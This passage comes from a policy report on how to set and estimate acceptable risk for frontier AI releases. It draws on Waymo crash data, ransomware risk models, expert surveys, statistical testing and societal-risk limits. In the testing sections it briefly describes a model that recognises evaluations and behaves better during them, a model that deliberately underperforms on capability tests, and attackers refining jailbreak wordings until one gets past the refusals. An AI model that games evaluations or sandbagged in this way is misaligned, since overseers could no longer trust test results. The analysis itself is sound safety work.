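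Kauppinen also applies the argument to the users of self-driving cars. If a well-maintained car goes out of control and must either hit a sunbather or take its passenger into a ravine, he thinks that by default more of the risk should fall on the passenger, because she chose an activity she knew might endanger others. Some object that she is merely unlucky, since she did nothing that other users don't do. He replies that she may be blameless because she was unlucky, but that this doesn't entitle her to pass the danger on to the sunbather. As her responsibility is slight, the car could draw lots, with perhaps a four in five chance of risking her life and a one in five chance of risking the sunbather's.

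In the invented AI release, the attacker is by far the most responsible, but nobody can redirect the attack towards him. The developer can, however, redirect the burden of prevention. Identity checks and refusals to answer certain laboratory questions burden users, and a delay burdens the developer as well. Leaving out these safeguards shifts the burden to third parties in the form of risk. Kauppinen's default would favour the safeguards even if their burden were somewhat greater than the expected harm they prevent. The argument is stronger against the developer than against an ordinary user, who can hardly foresee that her subscription might help to fund a dangerous product.

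### An 82% reduction and a freeway ban

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has published crash data covering 271.3 million miles through June 2026. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Crashes that injured people outside the cars were also less frequent, by 93% for pedestrians and 86% for cyclists.

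These figures are Waymo's own, but an independent study also found fewer crashes. According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. The exception was Austin, where Waymo's rate was higher. Waymo's more recent data show 84% fewer injury crashes there, but that is a different measure over a longer period.

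In November 2026, California nevertheless banned Waymo's cars from its freeways. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that three of the cars drove into an active construction closure on 5 November. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. The Department of Motor Vehicles cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones where people were working, and called the freeway operations an "imminent hazard". Waymo said the construction-zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, this was the second time in 2026 that safety problems had halted the company's freeway rides in the state, and it suspended them in its other markets as well.

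The ban doesn't contradict the crash data, because Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets. The company says it has driven too few freeway miles for a separate freeway comparison. An average also doesn't show how particular groups fare. Suppose that over some distance human drivers injure 100 people, one of them a road worker, while driverless cars injure 18, five of them road workers. Total injuries are 82% lower, but five times as many road workers are hurt. Nobody knows whether anything like this would happen on freeways. The department acted without waiting to find out, citing a repeated type of failure near people who can't easily get out of the way.

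Even after 271 million miles, Waymo also has too little data to tell whether its cars are involved in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. It reports deaths only together with serious injuries. That combined category has fallen by 95%, so a rise in deaths would be surprising but not impossible.

The result also depends on which human-driven cars are used for comparison. Lundgren (2024), in *A new standard for accident simulations for self-driving vehicles*, argues that we are choosing between future cars, so we should compare driverless cars with human-driven ones that use the best available safety technology. Waymo cites an insurance study over 25 million miles that partly addresses this. The company had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall, and 90% fewer than people driving recent models. But recent models don't necessarily have the best available safety technology.

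Even a perfect comparison of automated and human driving would not settle the moral question. Kauppinen accepts that automated traffic would almost certainly save lives, but doubts that it would necessarily save "the right lives". Waymo doesn't claim its data show that its cars are safe enough, and assesses that separately before releasing new software.

*Self-Driving Vehicles* (Hansson, Belin and Lundgren, 2021), an overview of the ethics of driverless cars, warns that low tolerance for accidents could delay systems that would make the roads much safer. So Hansson, who places heavy demands on people who impose risks, also counts excessive caution as an ethical problem. California's ban is fairly careful in this respect, because the cars can still use surface streets, where the evidence is good, and may return to freeways once Waymo shows that it has fixed the fault. A developer could similarly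 release a model for most purposes while withholding its most dangerous biological abilities.

### How far the analogy goes

Crashes are frequent enough to count. Waymo's cars had about 180 injury crashes, compared with about 1,020 expected at the human rate. An AI release that adds a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an attack would take 1.8 million years, on average, to produce 180 attacks. Accident statistics therefore can't be used to estimate such a probability, though other methods might work. For the frequent and smaller harms of AI, such as fraud or bad medical advice, a developer could collect data much as Waymo does.

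Waymo can also sensibly measure exposure in miles. It can compare its cars with human drivers in the same parts of the same cities, adjusting for differences in how dangerous the streets are. A frontier system has no obvious equivalent. The number of questions people ask it is a poor measure of the danger to third parties, because one attacker's questions may matter more than a billion harmless ones.

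Road users also endanger one another, whereas hardly any non-user could release a frontier system in return. People in Krügel and Uhl's survey could take on some of a stranger's risk by moving the car, but users of a frontier system can't take on the risk of an attack in that way. Even on the roads, the exchange of risk isn't perfectly fair, since a cyclist does much less damage to a car than the car does to her.

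The 2022 planner calculates collision probabilities by predicting where other road users will go, assuming they behave roughly as people usually do. Someone who wanted to cause harm would look for situations in which those predictions fail. Hansson, Belin and Lundgren point out that terrorists could hack a vehicle and make it crash, use one to carry a bomb, or disrupt a whole country's roads. A hack of an entire fleet would have much in common with the misuse of a frontier model. A formula for choosing a lane position would not help with such a hack, and Waymo's past crash rates wouldn't tell us much about its probability.

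Automated driving differs from frontier AI most in severity. A car crash can kill only a limited number of people, and the survey's scenarios never had more than five people in one of the other cars. The survey measured how people weigh five deaths against one, a much smaller scale than a thousand deaths, let alone a billion. Geisslinger and colleagues' formula also caps the harm to each person at 1.

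In the 2022 version, the greatest-harm term is 1 if anyone could die, so it is the same whether the invented release could kill one person or a thousand. The term is also 1 if the developer withholds the system, because people could die in an attack anyway. It therefore can't help the developer decide whether to release the system, and the thousand deaths count only through total risk, which multiplies them by their small probability.

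The inequality term does a little better. This version of the formula uses the average risk per person and the average difference between any two people's risks. If everyone alive is equally exposed, the average risk is 1.25 in 100 billion and the average difference is zero. If only the 10,000 people below the dam are exposed, the average risk is the same, but the average difference is 2.5 in 100 billion. With equal weights on the two terms, the release that endangers the valley counts as three times as bad as the one that endangers everyone.

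But the formula would give practically the same cost if one person faced a 1 in 10 chance of death instead of 10,000 people facing 1 in 100,000 each, because both look extremely concentrated when averaged over 8 billion people. The planner's maximum acceptable risk could distinguish the two cases, since almost any limit on individual risk would forbid a 1 in 10 chance of killing someone. This is a good reason to keep a fixed limit even when the formula already counts fairness. However, neither the formula nor the limit treats a thousand deaths in one attack as worse than a thousand deaths in separate accidents.

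## Whether the probability of harm from a frontier model can be estimated

The developer in the invented case knows that its release adds 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of an attack. A real developer would have to estimate that figure for a system the public has never used. If the estimate is a hundred times too low, comparing it with a threshold does more harm than good, because the comparison makes a dangerous release look responsible.

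### Building an estimate out of steps

A model that is not yet on the market has no accident record, so risk analysts describe a scenario, list the steps that must happen before anyone is harmed, ask experts how likely each step is, and combine the answers in a simulation. Ziosi and colleagues explain that nuclear engineers use similar methods, working backwards from a failure to its causes and forwards from an initial fault to its results.

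Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied this approach to cybercrime. They built nine models, ranging from an amateur who alters a company's invoices to a state agency that steals missile designs. Each model estimates a yearly loss in dollars:

expected loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × loss per success.

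This is much the same as Anterola and colleagues' formula for misuse, with the number of attempts split into two factors.

The chance of success is also a product. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods, divides attacks into 14 kinds of step, such as getting into a network, moving between its computers and copying data out. The models assume that an attack succeeds only if every relevant step does, so

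P(success) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given step 2) × …

One of the nine models covers ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, used against small and medium-sized companies. Murray and colleagues first estimated the risk without AI from government reports, industry surveys and past cases. They assumed ten gangs, each making 200 attempts a year, with a 6.4% chance of success and a loss of about $0.8 million per success:

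10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year.

These figures can be checked against real-world data. They imply that each gang collects about $2.1 million a year in ransom, or $210,000 per member before costs, which is a believable income for a criminal. Scaled up to all such gangs, they imply about $600 million a year, compared with the $813 million in ransom payments that the company Chainalysis counted worldwide in 2024. An estimate of the chance of a biological attack that has never happened can't be checked against any such total.

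The next step is to estimate the effect of AI. No data connect a model's test scores to the amount of crime it makes possible, so Murray and colleagues asked experts how many gangs there would be, and how often each step of an attack would succeed, if attackers had a model able to solve a particular hacking task. The tasks came from two benchmarks: Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. For each factor, an expert gave a best guess, the highest and lowest plausible values, and their confidence in that range.

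A Monte Carlo simulation then drew a random value for every factor from one expert's ranges, calculated the yearly loss, and repeated this many times with different draws and experts. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the experts are about the yearly loss.

### From $9 million to $1.7 billion

With the best AI of October 2025, the simulation gave these results for ransomware against smaller companies:

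| Factor | Low (5th percentile) | Most likely | High (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 4 | 12 | 58 |
| Attempts per gang a year | 71 | 215 | 588 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 0.4% | 1.6% | 15% |
| Total yearly loss | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |

The high total is about 200 times the low one. For an AI that can solve every task in both benchmarks, the range is $30 million to $2.9 billion, so the two ranges mostly overlap. Across the nine models, all four factors contribute similarly to the uncertainty, so better data on any one of them would not reduce it much.

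The most likely loss of $103 million is almost identical to the $102 million estimated without AI, although the model implies that AI makes this kind of crime worse. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because the $102 million comes from multiplying best guesses together, while the $103 million is the peak of a lopsided distribution whose average is much higher because of a few enormous results. When human experts supplied the estimates, the average was higher than at least three quarters of the simulated results. Expected harm is an average, so a company that compares its most likely figure with a limit on expected harm is using too low a number, which makes release easier to justify.

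Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and the nine who agreed to take part worked on only one of the nine models. For the other eight models, and for the figures in the table, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated five specialists with different backgrounds. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of gangs were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimates of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times as large as the simulated experts'.

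The humans made mistakes too. One estimated a factor at a third of its value without AI, apparently because they had overlooked the starting figure.

In two of the nine models, AI at the level of October 2025 reduced the risk. The simulated experts explained that unreliable tools might hinder skilled hackers, which is possible. But Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the original estimates had, and this lowers the average even if nothing about the crime has changed.

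The models also assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI, so they leave out the effect of developers' safeguards. They leave out improvements in defences too, and they probably handle rare, very large losses badly. Some of these omissions make the totals too high and others make them too low. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They published the numbers so that other experts can point to the factor they disagree with, which is hard to do with a label such as "moderate risk". That is a good reason to make numerical estimates, but it doesn't yet justify using them to decide whether to release an AI. Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores can create a false sense of precision.

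The invented release shows how quickly uncertainty grows. Suppose the developer guesses that the release will prompt ten extra attempts a year, that one in ten attackers will get past the safeguards, that one in a hundred of those will build a working weapon, and that one in a hundred of those will manage to kill a thousand people:

10 × 1/10 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000.

Each of the four guesses could easily be wrong by a factor of three. If all four are wrong by that much in the same direction, the true figure is 81 times higher or lower, which means 1 in 120 or 1 in 810,000. Independent errors would partly cancel, leaving a factor of about nine and a range from 1 in 1,100 to 1 in 90,000. But the errors may well not be independent. A developer who underestimates how much the system knows about biology will probably underestimate both how many people try to use it and how many succeed.

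### What 272 experts expect

Another method is to skip the steps and ask experts directly how likely a disaster is. The Delphi study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* did this for 24 kinds of risk, from discrimination and fraud to weapons and loss of privacy. Its respondents came from 37 countries and answered in up to three rounds between September and November 2025. After each round they saw the others' anonymous answers and reasons and could revise their own. They rated severity only for the risks they knew about, so 34 to 163 people rated each one.

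For each risk, respondents divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the following five years. They did this once assuming that organisations and governments would carry on as before, and once assuming that they would make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to something less tangible, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy.

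If nothing changed, the average estimated probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks, and about 21% for weapons and cyberattacks. With pragmatic efforts, the estimate for weapons and cyberattacks fell to 12%, but all 24 risks stayed above 5%.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the premise that the probabilities are small. Krügel and Uhl told people to assume that a collision was very unlikely, and most of the philosophers' examples, such as toast and Sunday drives, involve tiny risks. A 12% chance over five years is about 2.5% a year. That is 250 times the probability of harm from the invented release, and the harm could be a thousand times greater.

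However, the study is about AI as a whole. If 50 frontier releases a year contributed equally to that 2.5%, each would add 1 in 2,000, which again looks small. The premise may therefore be true of nearly every release but false of the industry as a whole.

The percentages may be too high or mean less than they seem to, for several reasons. One is that a loss of $100 billion counts as a catastrophe, as do a million deaths. With a life valued at $10 million, as before, that loss is equivalent to only 10,000 deaths. Fraud could plausibly cost that much without killing anyone, so a 5% chance of catastrophe is not a 5% chance of a million deaths.

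The respondents were also specialists in AI risk, many of whom had volunteered, and the study acknowledges that such experts often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do. Participants in forecasting tournaments have given probabilities of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, though for much larger catastrophes, such as one that kills 800 million people. The answer format may also have raised the results, since people who have to divide points among five boxes tend to put a few in each. An average also hides disagreement. It would be 5% if one respondent in ten answered 50% and the rest answered zero.

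Even if the panel's figure for weapons and cyberattacks were ten times too high, the chance of a catastrophe would still be 1.2% over five years. Few regulators would call that negligible. Developers therefore can't assume that the danger is small, although the study can't show how much any one model adds to it.

### Thirty thousand tests without a failure

Testing seems to offer a way to avoid relying on opinion. If a system fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually ask which value of p would make such a clean record only 5% likely:

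(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

After 300 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 1 in 100. A bound of 1 in 10,000 requires about 30,000 such trials, and aviation's figure of one in a billion would require three billion.

A developer could easily run 30,000 trials by automatically sending a model requests for help with a weapon and counting how often it complies. But the result would only set an upper limit on how often the model answers dangerous requests, which is one factor in the risk. To test the yearly probability of an attack in the same way, the developer would have to keep the system on the market for 30,000 years.

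Even the bound on dangerous answers depends on the trials being independent and resembling real use, and attackers undermine both conditions. Suppose the model complies with 1 in 10,000 dangerous requests. Someone who sends 10,000 of them at random has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer. A real attacker would instead drop the wordings that fail and refine those that nearly work. Once he found one that worked, he could reuse it or publish it, and the tested rate would no longer describe the requests people were sending.

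Testers may also have fewer independent trials than they think. *Bounding the Black Box* cites research in which slight changes of wording switched leading language models between refusing and complying 5 to 20% of the time. If 30,000 test requests consist of 300 basic wordings with 100 near-copies of each, and near-copies always succeed or fail together, the tester has only 300 independent trials and the bound is 1 in 100.

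After release, people also connect a model to new tools, retrain it or use it for tasks that nobody tested, so the old trials are evidence about a different system. The worst case is a model that recognises tests and behaves better in them. It could pass all 30,000 trials, and any more of the same kind, however dangerous it was in ordinary use. Testers would have to design tests that the model could not tell from real use, or observe it after release, when third parties already bear some of the risk.

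### A certificate for a failure rate

*Bounding the Black Box* proposes basing legal certification on statistical testing. A public authority would first choose the acceptable failure rate and the range of conditions in which it applies. Software would then test whether the system stays below that rate, without needing access to its inner workings. This stops engineers from quietly deciding how much risk is acceptable and lets an outsider repeat the test.

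For an image-recognition system, the method starts with a picture that the system classifies correctly and makes many slightly altered copies. For each copy, the software records the system's confidence in its highest-scoring wrong answer. If these scores follow a normal distribution, the software can calculate how often a wrong answer would outscore the correct one, even if none did in the sample. It repeats the process for many pictures, averages the results and adds a margin of error.

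The proposal illustrates this with a car's automatic emergency brake, which must recognise pedestrians. The limit is one failure in a billion hours, divided among causes such as glare, a scratched lens and sensor noise according to how often each occurs. The example shows how a certificate would work but includes no results from a real brake.

The margin of error is a serious obstacle to limits this low. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a general formula for how far a sample average can stray from the true one. For a margin of 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence, the formula requires

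n = ln(20) ÷ (2 × 0.0001²) ≈ 150 million pictures.

For one in a billion at 99% confidence, the proposal's inequality requires more than two billion billion samples. The inequality is very conservative, according to the proposal, and a sharper formula would need far fewer. But the estimates also contain errors. In one check on a language model, the method put the system's robustness to random typing errors at 94.44%, while an exhaustive count gave 94.61%. The two figures are close, but the gap of 0.17 percentage points is 17 times a limit of 1 in 10,000.

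Certification could work well for a brake, which is exposed to the same kinds of glare and noise every day, but it is of little use for the hypothetical release. The method explicitly excludes malicious attacks and requires normally distributed scores, which a language model often doesn't produce. The certificate also lapses if the conditions of use change materially, as they probably would within weeks for a general-purpose model.

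### Roulette and the jungle

Hansson calls treating doubtful probabilities as if they were known the "tuxedo fallacy", after the clothes people wear in casinos. A roulette player knows the exact odds. Hansson thinks that most real decisions are more like those of an explorer entering an unknown jungle, who can't even list all the dangers, and that analysts too often treat them like roulette. In his encyclopedia entry, he contrasts a component with a long, well-documented history, whose failure rate people can treat as known, with a new and untried one, whose expected failure rate they need to keep revising.

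In another of Hansson's examples, experts report that a new microorganism has a 1 in 100 million chance of mutating into something dangerous. He points out that the people who receive this report may mainly have to decide whether to accept the estimate, and only then whether to accept a risk of that size.

A calculation shows why this matters most for very small numbers. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the developer's risk model is badly wrong, and that the true probability of an attack would then be 1 in 100. For the invented release, the overall probability is

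0.99 × 1/10,000 + 0.01 × 1/100 ≈ 1/5,000,

about twice the official estimate. If the developer had instead claimed to meet the FAA's figure, with a probability of 1 in 10 million, the same 1% chance of error would raise the overall probability to about 1 in 10,000, a thousand times the claim. The smaller the estimate, the more the real risk depends on whether the estimators made a mistake.

The probability this calculation produces summarizes the developer's opinions, because the 1% and the 1 in 100 are themselves guesses. If the chance of a bad error were 10% instead of 1%, the result would be about 1 in 900. A decision theorist might answer that the calculation still solves the problem, since it turns doubt about the probability into a single new probability. That is a fair reply because the developer has to decide somehow, but a regulator should see the range behind the figure before comparing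 it with a threshold.

### Measuring abilities instead

The difficulty of estimating risk is the main argument for capability thresholds, since evaluators can at least measure abilities. Abilities are also a better guide to danger than the amount of computing power used in training. Koessler and colleagues would derive these thresholds from a risk threshold in four steps:

1. Decide how much risk is acceptable.
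2. Build a risk model that traces the path from the system to the harm.
3. Use the risk model to find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit.
4. Find the safeguards that would bring the risk back below the limit, and require them for any system that reaches that level.

In the invented case, suppose the limit is a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of an attack that kills a thousand people. Let a be the share of attackers who, once past the safeguards, can build a weapon with the system's help. The developer's other guesses stay the same, so the risk is

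10 × 1/10 × a × 1/100 = a/100.

This reaches the limit when a is 1 in 1,000, so that is the capability threshold. The invented system is above the threshold, at 1 in 100. The developer may release it only if its safeguards stop 99% of attackers, up from 90% now.

Evaluators can't observe *a* directly, because they can't run a trial with a thousand terrorists. They might instead test whether novices can complete a harmless laboratory procedure with the system's help, but experts would then have to judge which test result corresponds to a probability of 1 in 1,000. Murray and colleagues asked for the same kind of judgement when they linked results on hacking puzzles to the number of ransomware gangs.

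So a capability threshold implies an estimate of risk. A company that requires no extra safeguards below the threshold is treating the risk there as acceptable, even if nobody has calculated it. Murray and colleagues add that a company that never measures risk can't say how much its safeguards reduce it, or whether they are sufficient.

Defenders of capability thresholds can accept this and still prefer them. Experts make the hidden estimate once, before any launch depends on the answer. Outsiders can also check more easily whether a system passed a test than whether its risk is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. These are good reasons to use capability thresholds in everyday decisions, but they don't justify keeping the derivation secret or skipping it. The derivation also goes out of date. If the number of attempts rose from ten a year to a hundred, the same level of ability would carry ten times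 the risk, and testing the system would not reveal the increase.

A safety margin can allow for some of this. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires one to cover, for example, improvements to a model after testing and evaluations that miss some of its capabilities. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often leave the margin out. If the hypothetical developer thought its risk model might be wrong by a factor of nine, it could set the capability threshold at 1 in 9,000 instead of 1 in 1,000.

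### When a rough estimate is enough

A wide range around an estimate is a problem only if the limit falls inside that range. The next table applies four limits from earlier in the report's invented case to two estimates, which could be wrong in either direction by factors of nine and 81 respectively.

| Limit | Wrong by up to 9 times | Wrong by up to 81 times |
|---|---|---|
| Individual risk of 1 in a million a year, everyone equally exposed | Passes | Passes |
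| One expected death a year | Passes (0.9 at most) | Undecided (0.001 to 8.1) |
| 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of a thousand deaths | Fails (1 in 90,000 at best) | Undecided (1 in 810,000 to 1 in 120) |
| The FAA's 1 in 10,000 expected casualties | Fails | Fails (12 times the limit at best) |

With the smaller error, the developer can tell whether the risk exceeds each of the four limits, even though the highest plausible risk is 81 times the lowest. With the larger error, it can still tell for two of them. The objection that nobody can estimate the risk precisely is therefore weaker than it sounds, though the developer still has to be right about how large its error could be.

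Rough estimates are also enough for some comparisons. In the developer's model, a safeguard that halves the share of attackers who get through also halves the expected harm, whether there are five attempts a year or fifty. The uncertain factors cancel, so the developer can rank safeguards against the same attack without knowing the total risk, but it needs the total to decide whether a safeguard is worth its cost.

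Cheap tests can sometimes settle the matter too. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, suggest starting with simple tests and moving to expensive ones only if the results are worrying or unclear. Their example is a model that might find unknown flaws in software. In the first test, HonestCyberEval, evaluators show the model the section of code that contains a planted flaw. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to find flaws by itself, so the evaluators can stop there. Success is much less informative, so they would then run more realistic and expensive tests, such as BountyBench or CyberGym.

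A model's failure on an easy test puts an upper bound on the probability of harm only if the model lacks the capability being tested. It may instead fail because the evaluators used it badly or because it deliberately underperformed. Frontier models are also the most likely to pass easy tests, so this bound is easiest to get for weak models, where it is least needed.

If the limit still falls inside the range, someone has to decide whether to favour the developer or third parties. The developer gains from the release and can usually wait or add a safeguard, while third parties can do neither. This is a reason to compare the limit with the top of the range rather than with the best guess. Such a rule would tempt developers to report ranges that are too narrow, so outside assessors would have to check the ranges as well as the best guesses. Under a limit of one expected death a year, the invented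 developer with the larger error would have to assume 8.1 deaths. It could then look for better evidence or add safeguards that cut the risk to a ninth. Those safeguards would lower the top of the range to 0.9, even though the true probability would still be unknown.

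## Small probabilities of mass death

Even with a perfect estimate of the probability, a developer would not know how to judge it if a thousand deaths in one attack are worse than a thousand deaths in separate accidents. Expected harm treats the two as equal. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hansson tests this with a choice between a 1 in 1,000 chance that one person will die and a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty people will die. The expected harms are

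1/1,000 × 1 = 0.001 deaths and 1/100,000 × 50 = 0.0005 deaths,

so anyone who minimises expected deaths has to take the second risk. Many cautious people would prefer the first, since it can't kill more than one person, and Hansson finds that preference reasonable.

But acting on this cautious preference leads to about fifty more deaths for each disaster it avoids. If a government faced this choice 100,000 times and always took the first risk, about a hundred people would die, one at a time. If it always took the second, there would be one accident on average, with fifty deaths.

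A defender can answer that fifty deaths in one disaster do more damage than fifty separate deaths. If the dead all come from one village, the survivors may also lose their doctor, their school and most of their friends. We could count these losses as part of the severity and still multiply it by the probability. The second risk would then have the greater expected harm if the disaster were worse than a hundred separate deaths. This is a good defence because people who want extra protection against disasters must then say what the extra harm is. Sandia National Laboratories' *Evaluation of Risk Acceptance Criteria for Transporting Hazardous Materials* (2020), a survey for the US railway regulator, notes that people mind one crash with ten deaths more than ten crashes with one death each. This is weaker evidence of extra harm, because public feeling may partly reflect news coverage.

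Some decision theorists adjust the probabilities instead of the severities, replacing each probability p with a "decision weight" r(p) that can exaggerate small chances. If r(p) is the square root of p, for instance, Hansson's first risk scores about 0.03 and his second about 0.16, so the second is now worse. Such weights generally don't add up to 1, so later versions also make each weight depend on the outcome's rank from worst to best.

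Hansson distinguishes this kind of caution from pessimism. A pessimist thinks the disaster is more likely than the evidence suggests, whereas a cautious person accepts the evidence and still avoids the worst outcome. A regulator who uses the highest estimate in a range and then applies a stricter limit for disasters allows for the danger twice.

### Limits that tighten as the death toll rises

Engineers build this kind of caution into limits on societal risk, which they write as

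F(N) = C / Nᵃ.

F(N) is the highest accepted yearly frequency of events that kill N or more people. The constant C sets the overall strictness, and the exponent a determines how fast the accepted frequency falls as N rises.

Two real limits start at the same point and then diverge. NFPA 59A, an American fire-safety standard for liquefied natural gas plants, uses a = 1 and C = 0.001 for its upper limit. A Dutch guide value for transporting dangerous goods uses a = 2 and C = 0.01.

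| Deaths (N or more) | American gas plants, a = 1 | Dutch transport routes, a = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in 10,000 a year |
| 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 million |
| 1 million (extrapolated) | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 trillion |

With a = 1, frequency times deaths is always 0.001, so a tenfold rise in deaths requires a tenfold fall in frequency. According to Sandia, engineers usually call this "risk neutral". If a plant is exactly at the limit for every size of accident, accidents with 10 to 100 deaths contribute about 0.0023 expected deaths a year, and accidents with 100 to 1,000 deaths contribute the same amount. With a = 2, each tenfold band may contribute only a tenth as much as the band below it.

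The exponent also measures how much caution Hansson's example requires. If a disaster that kills N people is Nᵃ times as bad as one death, his two risks are equally bad when 50ᵃ = 100, so a is about 1.18. Preferring the first risk therefore requires an exponent only slightly above 1. With the Dutch exponent, the second risk is 25 times as bad as the first.

The Dutch figures come from a decree in the Staatsblad (2013), the official gazette of the Netherlands. The decree gives yearly chances of 1 in 10,000 for ten or more deaths and 1 in a million for a hundred or more, and the same line gives 1 in 100 million for a thousand or more. Sandia's survey gives a constant for Dutch transport that is ten times smaller, so a limit copied from the survey would be ten times stricter than the decree's.

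The Dutch value was also only a guide. According to Omgevingsweb, a Dutch website on planning law, the authorities could depart from it if they gave reasons, whereas the limit on individual risk was binding. Newer rules replace the guide value with "attention areas" around dangerous sites.

### Opposite verdicts from the same two numbers

Koessler and colleagues, drawing on Sandia's survey, report that the frequencies regulators accept for a thousand deaths range from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year. The invented release adds 1 in 10,000, which is 100 to 10 million times these limits. The most lenient limit is for British transport of dangerous goods, but Sandia's formula for it gives 1 in 10 million, which would make the factor 1,000. The British scheme also has an upper line above which a risk is unacceptable, and the release is exactly on that line, which is 1 in 10,000 for a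 thousand deaths.

Yet the same release passed the limit on individual risk by a factor of 80,000. Both verdicts use its probability p and its death toll N, but the average individual risk also depends on the number of people exposed, M:

p × N / M must be below 1 in a million.

The American gas limit caps p × N itself at 0.001, however many people are exposed, and the release has 0.1.

The two limits coincide when M is 1,000, so an operator who satisfies one will roughly satisfy the other if the plant has a thousand neighbours. Each additional person exposed loosens the individual limit but leaves the societal one unchanged, and releasing a frontier model exposes everyone. Residents need the individual figure to know their own chance of dying, while a government needs the societal one to prepare for mass death.

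### One factory or the whole world

The factor of 10 million depends on what each limit covers. The Dutch rules for factories, in the Staatsblad (2004), define group risk as the chance that at least 10, 100 or 1,000 people die because they were in a single installation's area of influence. Sandia found that Dutch transport limits apply to one kilometre of route, Swiss ones to 100 metres of road tunnel and the International Maritime Organization's to one ship. The lenient British limit covers transport overall.

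Part of the range therefore comes from the size of the unit to which each limit applies. The upper Swiss line for a thousand deaths is 1 in a billion for each 100-metre section of tunnel. A hundred kilometres of tunnel contain 1,000 sections, and if each were at that line, the combined chance would be 1 in a million. If 10,000 factories each had a 1 in 100 million chance of killing a thousand people, their combined chance would be 1 in 10,000, the same as for the invented release. A developer could argue that a model used all over the world should be allowed as much risk as a whole industry, not just as much as one factory.

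That would be reasonable for a single model, but 50 such releases would together add a yearly chance of 1 in 200, and the total would keep rising as long as old models stayed in use. Factories also fail mostly for local reasons, whereas a trick that defeats a model's safeguards in one country will probably work in every country.

Sandia rejects per-kilometre risk limits for trains carrying natural gas because a long route can pass when a short one with the same expected deaths fails. A railway could even increase its permitted risk by lengthening the route. An AI developer that divided its risk by the number of users or countries would have the same perverse incentive to expand. Koessler and colleagues suggest that an AI threshold may need to count harm anywhere in the world, and such a threshold needs its own numerical limit.

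Some regulators end the line at a thousand deaths. Belgian regional authorities and Hong Kong rule out any installation that could kill more people than that in one accident. Sandia adds that it may be impossible to prove that such an accident has a frequency of exactly zero, so many analysts continue the line downwards instead. A chemical company can try to comply with the cutoff by storing less chlorine, but a developer has no similar way to cap the number of people a general-purpose model could help to kill.

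Proving a frequency of 1 in 100 billion is hardly easier. A developer might reach such a figure by multiplying the failure rates of several safeguards. Hansson's example is a factory hall with three safety valves that each fail 1 time in 1,000. The product is 1 in a billion, but a single fire or maintenance mistake could disable all three. Three filters on a model's answers may likewise share a weakness, particularly if the same team trained them on the same data.

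### When severity has no ceiling

Tables for chemical plants can stop at a few thousand deaths, but some people think advanced AI could kill everyone. Measured by expected harm, a 1 in 80 billion chance of killing all 8 billion people is as bad as the invented release, since both come to 0.1 expected deaths.

Extinction would also prevent future people from existing. Suppose we count those people too, and 10 million billion of them would otherwise exist. Raising the chance of extinction by 1 in a trillion would then mean an expected loss of 10,000 lives, ten times the death toll of the invented attack. The developer's decision would depend on a change in probability that no test or expert could distinguish from zero.

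The argument can also support the release. A developer could speculate that its system will help to prevent a pandemic and so lower the chance of extinction by 2 in a trillion. That would be worth 20,000 lives, enough to justify the release even if the attack were certain. Philosophers call a decision rule "fanatical" if it lets tiny chances of enormous outcomes override everything else. Aversion to disasters makes the problem worse. Raising a from 1 to 2 makes the death of everyone alive 64 trillion times as bad as a thousand deaths, rather than 8 million times.

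One remedy is to ignore probabilities below some minimum, such as 1 in a million. This excludes the trillionths, which nobody can estimate anyway, but the result depends on how people describe the danger. If the attacker might strike any of 1,000 cities, each city's chance of an attack is 1 in 10 million, and a developer who listed the cities separately could ignore them all. To prevent this, a regulator would have to add up all the ways a release could cause mass death before applying the minimum. The regulator would also have to add up the risks from different releases, since a thousand dangers just below the minimum amount to nearly 1 in 1,000. The remedy still wouldn't remove catastrophe from the debate about AI, because the experts in the Delphi study gave it a probability of several per cent, far above any plausible minimum.

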